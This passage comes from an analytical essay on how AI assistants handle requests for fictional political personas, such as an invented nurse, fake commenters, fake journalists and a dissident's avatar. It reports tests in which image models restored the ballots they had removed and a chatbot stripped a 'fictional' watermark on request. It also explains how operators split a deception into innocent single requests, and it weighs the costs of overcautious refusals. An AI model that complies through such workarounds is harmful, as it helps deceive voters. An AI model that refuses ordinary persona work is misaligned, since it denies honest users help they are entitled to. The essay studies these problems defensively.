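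Companies that sell talking avatars can set much stricter rules, because fewer of their customers need political content. Because Synthesia banned political content, it did not have to decide whether the Wolf News presenters were impersonations. The same ban would also have excluded the Venezuelan journalists who made El Pana.

### What models do when asked

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, tested how popular AI tools handle election falsehoods. Ahmed (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six chatbots declined to endorse false claims about rigged machines or mass fraud in text, even when pressed. But every tool the team asked for images, video or audio produced something convincing and false. One image showed an AI-generated person stuffing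 a stack of postal ballots into a drop box. Like the nurse, that person does not exist, so nobody could complain of being impersonated.

The text result fits a separate test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time, though two gave ambiguous or hedging replies to 22% and 18% of them. Companies seem to have become fairly good at stopping models from telling a user something false. A request for a spokesperson is different because the user already knows the content is false and wants help presenting it to someone else.

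Some of the refusals the Brennan Center got were easy to undo. When asked for a scene of ballot tampering, Runway, a video and image generator, drew it with ordinary mail instead of ballots. Gemini put the ballots back when the team gave it the picture and asked. One version of ChatGPT refused to produce a fake government memo but offered one with a "fictional" watermark, which it would not remove. ChatGPT's faster version removed the watermark on request. By October OpenAI had fixed this, and ChatGPT answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini, however, had dropped the visible watermark it put on its images in the spring.

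Ahmed does not describe a request for a persona with a life story. The closest published test is Anthropic's, from April 2026, and it covers two of the company's own models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. It had two parts:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 single prompts about elections, half harmful and half legitimate | 100% appropriate | 99.8% appropriate |
| Simulated conversations that build up an influence operation step by step, with tactics such as fake personas | 94% appropriate | 90% appropriate |

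The models made more mistakes when the purpose emerged over several messages. A 6% failure rate understates the risk, because a determined operator can restart the conversation. Anthropic adds extra monitoring when it releases these models, so the failure rate in actual use may be lower. The legitimate half of the single prompts included requests for campaign material, and the high scores suggest that the models seldom refused them. Anthropic does not report how often the models refused novelists or people who needed a pseudonym.

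Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and a stronger model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction. The models can therefore do much of this work, and they refuse because of training and safeguards that other developers may not add. Olejnik's four small models, for example, never refused to play a political persona.

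*SpecEval* (2025), an older audit that checked 16 models against their own developers' published rules, shows that the same models can handle one half of this problem well and the other poorly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed 79% of OpenAI's rules on average but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models were better at avoiding judgemental refusals. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

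A better test of spokesperson requests would use matched prompts. Testers would ask for the same monologue in a nurse's voice for a novel, a labelled advertisement, an unlabelled advertisement and a real nurse who needs to hide their identity. They would count wrong refusals as carefully as wrong compliance, because a model that refused all four requests would score perfectly on a test of harmful requests alone.

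### Refuse, help freely, or help with part of it

One position is that an assistant should refuse to create any political persona whose audience won't know that it is invented. A persona that depends on hiding this rarely has an honest use. A clear rule is also harder to argue around than a case-by-case judgement, and the Brennan Center's tests show the weakness of partial refusals. Ahmed suggests that an outright refusal may sometimes be the best answer, and wants companies to treat election content with extra caution. An assistant also answers the same request from thousands of people, so a lenient approach can supply personas to many operators.

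The word "undisclosed" is hard for an assistant to apply because it describes how somebody publishes a persona, which usually hasn't happened when the request arrives. In practice, the assistant would have to either refuse all requests for realistic political characters, which would stop novelists, or believe whatever users say about labels, which would stop only liars careless enough to reveal their plans.

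The opposite position is that an assistant should help with any lawful persona and leave misuse to be handled by whoever can see it. The same monologue can be a scene in a play, a classroom exercise or a fraud, and no one can tell which from the words alone. The Model Spec takes this view of spam and scams. OpenAI considers them hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they concern "how content is used after it is generated", so it relies on enforcement across its systems. Refusals also most affect people without alternatives. A well-funded operator can run an open model, while a council candidate with no staff may go without an advertisement.

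Companies also have no public consensus to enforce. OpenAI found that people's preferences matched rankings based on its Model Spec about 80% of the time, and that political content was among the subjects where the two diverged. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". A company that takes this aim seriously will hesitate to decide which political characters people may write.

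This position depends on somebody else catching the misuse, and platforms and editors have a poor record of doing so. TikTok left 304 linked accounts up until journalists asked about them, and the editors who published Ervin B. Hoskins had no way to see how he was made. Some users also state the intended deception in their request. If a user asks for testimony from a woman who does not exist and says viewers must think she is real, the assistant already has all the information a platform would need to catch the misuse.

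Under a middle position, an assistant should help with a character's voice, face, opinions and arguments, but should not supply anything that would mislead an audience about something it relies on. This rules out first-hand testimony by a person who never had the experience, concealment of who is paying, and one person posing as a crowd. Anthropic's usage policy follows roughly these lines. The same limits apply to text, drawings and video, and to an AI-generated nurse as to an actress in scrubs who gives a false name.

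Users can get around this position by lying, or by lifting a speech out of a pretend novel and posting it. This is a real weakness, but it is limited because a user who disguises the request must also remove the fictional setting, add the specific hospital and date, and repeat this for every persona. The position accepts some misuse of single pieces so that assistants can help the much larger number of people who want a character for honest reasons. It is strictest about requests for crowds of personas, because few honest requests need what it withholds there.

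Refusing can be right for one request and wrong for another, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a monologue by a nurse whose hospital has closed. Twenty of them plan to pass it off as real, and half of those would give up if the assistant refused. Refusing everybody prevents 10 deceptions and turns away 980 honest people. Now suppose 1,000 people ask for fifty comments by different residents attacking one named candidate, and 900 of them plan to post the comments as real. If half of those would give up, refusing prevents 450 deceptions and turns away 100 honest people, most of whom could use labeled samples instead.

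Refusing a request for a fictional spokesperson harms some honest users more than others. A novelist loses an hour, or a little trust in the tool. A satirist may lose the joke, since satire often needs a deadpan tone and a real politician's name, and an assistant that is overcautious about both will write something weak. A small campaign loses most in the last week, when it can't hire someone instead. A dissident may lose the only safe way to speak, or may turn to a worse tool that keeps records or uses someone else's face. Few of the people who ask for personas are dissidents, so a company that counts only wrong refusals per thousand requests will hardly notice the harm to them.

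### Asking what the persona is for

When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI says its model should normally assume the best and should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking insults honest users and doesn't identify dishonest ones, who know which answer will get them help. Even the Zurich researchers, who had an academic purpose, falsely told their model that Reddit users had consented.

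Asking whether viewers will know that the nurse is a character is useful even if it doesn't serve as a test, because the answer affects how to write the script. A user who hadn't thought about it may decide to add a notice that she's fictional, and one who wants her to seem real may say so. The assistant can also skip the question and include the notice in the first draft, so that the user has to ask for its removal. It then needs to refuse to remove it, unlike the fast version of ChatGPT that removed the watermark from the memo.

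### Six requests

The positions agree about the easiest cases and disagree about the rest.

| Request | Refuse undisclosed political personas | Help freely | Help with the character, not the deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demagogue for a novel | Help | Help | Help |
| A labelled campaign avatar | Help | Help | Help, without a false life story |
| The invented nurse, unlabelled | Refuse | Help | Write the argument but not the testimony |
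| Fifty commenters with life stories | Refuse | Help | Offer arguments, or samples marked as samples |
| A biography for a journalist who does not exist | Refuse if editors will see it | Help | Provide a template or an honest pen-name note |
| A dissident's protective avatar | Refuse unless viewers know the face is false | Help | Help, with a notice that the speaker is hiding |

### A novel's demagogue

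A novelist asks for a speech by a charismatic politician who blames a made-up minority for a made-up country's troubles, and wants readers to feel its appeal. Such a request usually includes evidence that the novel exists, such as a plot, other characters and the speech's place in the book. The assistant can't prove that there is a novel, but this hardly matters because a speech about an imaginary country is of little use to anyone running for office in a real one.

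For a speech in fiction, the assistant's questions should be about craft, such as who is in the crowd and whether the reader already distrusts the speaker. The assistant should write the speech at full strength, because readers won't learn why people follow a demagogue if every line comes with a correction. It should treat satire the same way, including satire of real parties, as long as the people who see it will recognise it as satire.

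The assistant should stop treating the request as fiction when the imaginary country acquires a real candidate and an election date, and the user wants the speech cut into posts without the character's name. A persuasive speech for a real candidate can still be legitimate, so the assistant should then apply the rules for campaign writing. A working pamphlet for a real armed group, however, doesn't become acceptable because a character wrote it. OpenAI prohibits praise for extremist agendas that promote violence and treats a recruiting pamphlet as a violation even with a disclaimer attached.

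### A labelled campaign avatar

A city council campaign identifies itself and asks an assistant for a two-minute script for "Maya", an animated or realistic presenter whom it promises to label as AI-generated. The assistant can't verify the campaign's identity or its promise, but a campaign that gave its name in the advertisement would be easy to catch if it left out the label.

The AI company's own policy matters more here than any general principle. OpenAI allows help with remarks that "will be delivered by a person" and with slogans and themes, but prohibits campaign advertisements made at scale and public-facing campaign chatbots. Because Maya is not a person, ChatGPT should probably help the campaign plan and brainstorm but leave somebody else to write the final script for distribution. OpenAI justifies this caution by saying that the public and governments need time to adapt to AI,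 but it means a campaign gets less help with an openly artificial presenter than with a human candidate reading the same words. Anthropic's rules allow Claude to write the script.

An assistant that may help should ask where the advertisement will run, because the location can make it illegal. A realistic Maya would break the rules in Brazil, and in South Korea during the last 90 days before an election, even if the campaign labelled her clearly. In New York she might need the state's own notice. The script should have Maya present the candidate's record on the campaign's behalf. It should not give her a childhood in the neighbourhood or a struggle to pay the rent, because an AI label would not tell viewers that the story is invented. If the campaign wants a resident's story, the assistant can help it interview one. If the campaign wants Maya to answer voters' messages, Anthropic requires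 her to tell them at the start that she is an AI.

### The invented nurse

A user asks an AI assistant for a forty-second, first-person script in which a nurse of nineteen years blames a named candidate for closing her hospital. The assistant can't tell from the request alone whether the user is the nurse, a friend helping her, a playwright, or a political operator who invented her. Many nurses have lost their jobs, and some of them want help making a video.

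The most useful question is whether the script is someone's own account or a character's. If the user says the account is real, the assistant should work from the facts the user gives and ask for any that are missing. It should not make up the ward, the nineteen years or the last conversation with a patient. An operator can still invent those details and type them in, but the assistant will not have made up the evidence. A real nurse will get an accurate script, which protects her if the candidate challenges it.

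If the user says the nurse is a character, the assistant can still write the scene and include a line such as "This nurse is a fictional character." It can also draft an advertisement that makes the accusation directly, with the date of the vote and a link to the record.

The assistant should refuse once the user makes clear that the nurse doesn't exist and that voters should believe she does. All three companies' rules, interpreted according to their purpose, prohibit this. The assistant should keep refusing if the user asks again, but it should refuse only the false testimony and still help with the honest advertisement.

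### Fifty commenters with life stories

A user asks for fifty comments opposing a new housing scheme, each from a different resident with a name, a job and a personal reason. This request is more suspicious than the others because the user may want to pass off one person's opinion as that of fifty. But the user could also have an honest reason, such as staging a mock public meeting for a class, writing a forum into a novel, or training a company's filter against fake comments.

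In all of those uses, the comments work just as well if each one is labelled as a sample. An assistant can ask where the comments will appear, or write them as a numbered, labelled set inside an obvious frame, such as the minutes of an imaginary meeting. For a real campaign against the scheme, it can list the arguments residents might have, write one strong letter for the user to sign, or help to organise a petition. Real neighbours can then say what they think in their own words.

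An assistant should not produce the unmarked version for a live consultation or help make the comments look unconnected, whatever reason the user gives. Anthropic and OpenAI both call this practice astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. The life stories make it worse, but the main problem is that the comments misrepresent how many people object. Fifty short comments with invented names and no stories would still do so, as the millions of fake comments on net neutrality did.

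### A biography for a journalist who does not exist

"Write a short professional biography for Daniel Reed, a freelance journalist who covers human rights and conflict" is an ordinary request, and nothing in it suggests that Reed is invented. ChatGPT wrote a biography of this kind for a member of Bogus Bylines. But an assistant that doubted every such request would be useless to the many freelancers who want help writing their own biographies.

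A competent human writer would ask Reed where he has worked and what he has published. The assistant should do the same and leave blanks where the user gives no answer. A real freelancer can easily supply these facts. A user who replies "make something up" has said that the credentials are false, and the assistant can then ask what they're for. A character in a game can have any career. For a website template, obvious placeholders are better than the name of a plausible newspaper.

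If the biography is going to an editor, the assistant should not invent a career for the spokesperson. Anthropic prohibits misrepresenting professional credentials, and Google's clause on misleading claims of expertise could also apply, depending on the subject. The assistant can instead write a note for a pen name, for example that the author writes under a pseudonym and that the editor knows who they are. For that note to be accurate, the user has to tell the editor their real identity.

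Requests about the persona's articles are harder to judge, because a request to polish a finished column looks the same whoever sends it. The assistant should polish the column, since a stricter rule would punish honest writers for what other people do.

### A dissident's protective avatar

A woman asks an AI assistant for a realistic face and voice. She says she wants to describe police abuses in her country and will be arrested if anyone recognises her. The assistant cannot tell whether she is telling the truth or working for a rival government. It should not try to verify her story, because her name, city and employer would prove nothing and would create a record that could hurt her if anyone obtained it. It does need to know who her audience is and what she needs them to believe.

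It can then offer several things:

- A drawn or blurred face is the simplest choice, and it avoids the Brazilian and South Korean bans on realistic video.
- If she needs a realistic face, it should come from no particular person's photograph, and someone should check it for accidental likenesses. A stranger who resembles it could be arrested in her place.
- A short notice can tell viewers that she has changed her face and name for her safety.
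- A news outlet or human rights group that has checked her identity privately can vouch for her, which the assistant cannot do.

Without the notice, she is arguably using a fake persona to mislead people about the origin of her account, contrary to the letter of Anthropic's policy. If she includes it, viewers know that they are hearing from someone whose identity they can't check, so the policy's reason for prohibiting the persona largely disappears. The notice also solves the problem for the frightened nurse. An operative could falsely add the same notice, but would lose much of the trust that comes with a name and a face.

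The assistant should not give an avatar authority that the woman behind it doesn't have. A false name protects her, but a false career as a police inspector would give her unearned credibility, as Martin Aspen's creator did by presenting an anonymous author as a Swiss security analyst. The assistant also shouldn't turn one woman's avatar into ten women who confirm one another's accounts. If ten real witnesses need protection, each of their avatars can carry a notice, and the outlet that vouches for them can state how many witnesses there are.

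### Why single requests look innocent

An operator can usually split a deception into separate requests. No assistant should refuse to provide a name, a biography, a portrait, a corrected column or a polite email to an editor when asked for just one of them, but together they make a journalist who does not exist. The operator can make these requests on different days, in separate conversations, or to different companies, using one for the portrait and another for the text. An assistant that considers each request in isolation may answer every one correctly and still build the whole persona.

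The lower scores in Anthropic's multi-step test suggest the same weakness, even though that test kept all the steps in a single conversation. When an operator spreads the steps over weeks, a model that can't see earlier conversations has even less information to connect the steps.

The company can connect the personas because it can see the account. It might see that one customer has written biographies for seven freelancers with the same interests, or that the same column went out under two names. It can also compare where the customer connects from with where the persona claims to live. This is how OpenAI could link Hoskins to the six other journalists when a dozen outlets could not. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to flag likely violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Google combines automated systems with human review and can restrict an account after repeated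 violations.

Usage patterns can mislead too. A game studio may create hundreds of characters in an afternoon, and a public relations firm writes biographies for strangers all day. A novelist with a large cast will look more suspicious than a careful operator with one persona, and researchers who study influence operations will look the most suspicious. An unusual pattern is a good reason for a person to review an account, but not for software to close it automatically. Google lets customers appeal restrictions, and Anthropic states that a blocked answer does not by itself mean that the customer broke a rule.

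Account review also comes late. The seven invented journalists had been publishing for about a year by the time OpenAI had banned all the accounts behind them. An operator can spread the work over several accounts, which Anthropic prohibits but can't always detect, or move it to a model on their own computer, where there is no account to review. Companies could shorten the delay by telling one another which personas they have found. Meta, for example, had already come across the name Michael Harrison in March. Sharing a name and a writing sample would reveal much less about other customers than sharing their conversations.

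A dissident who uses a fictional spokesperson has more reason than most people to fear review, because a stranger may read what she typed. Reviewers can judge what her account produces without establishing who she is. They need to inquire further when one customer creates twelve faces that all claim to be eyewitnesses, but not when a customer creates one face that tells one story, with a notice that the speaker is hiding.
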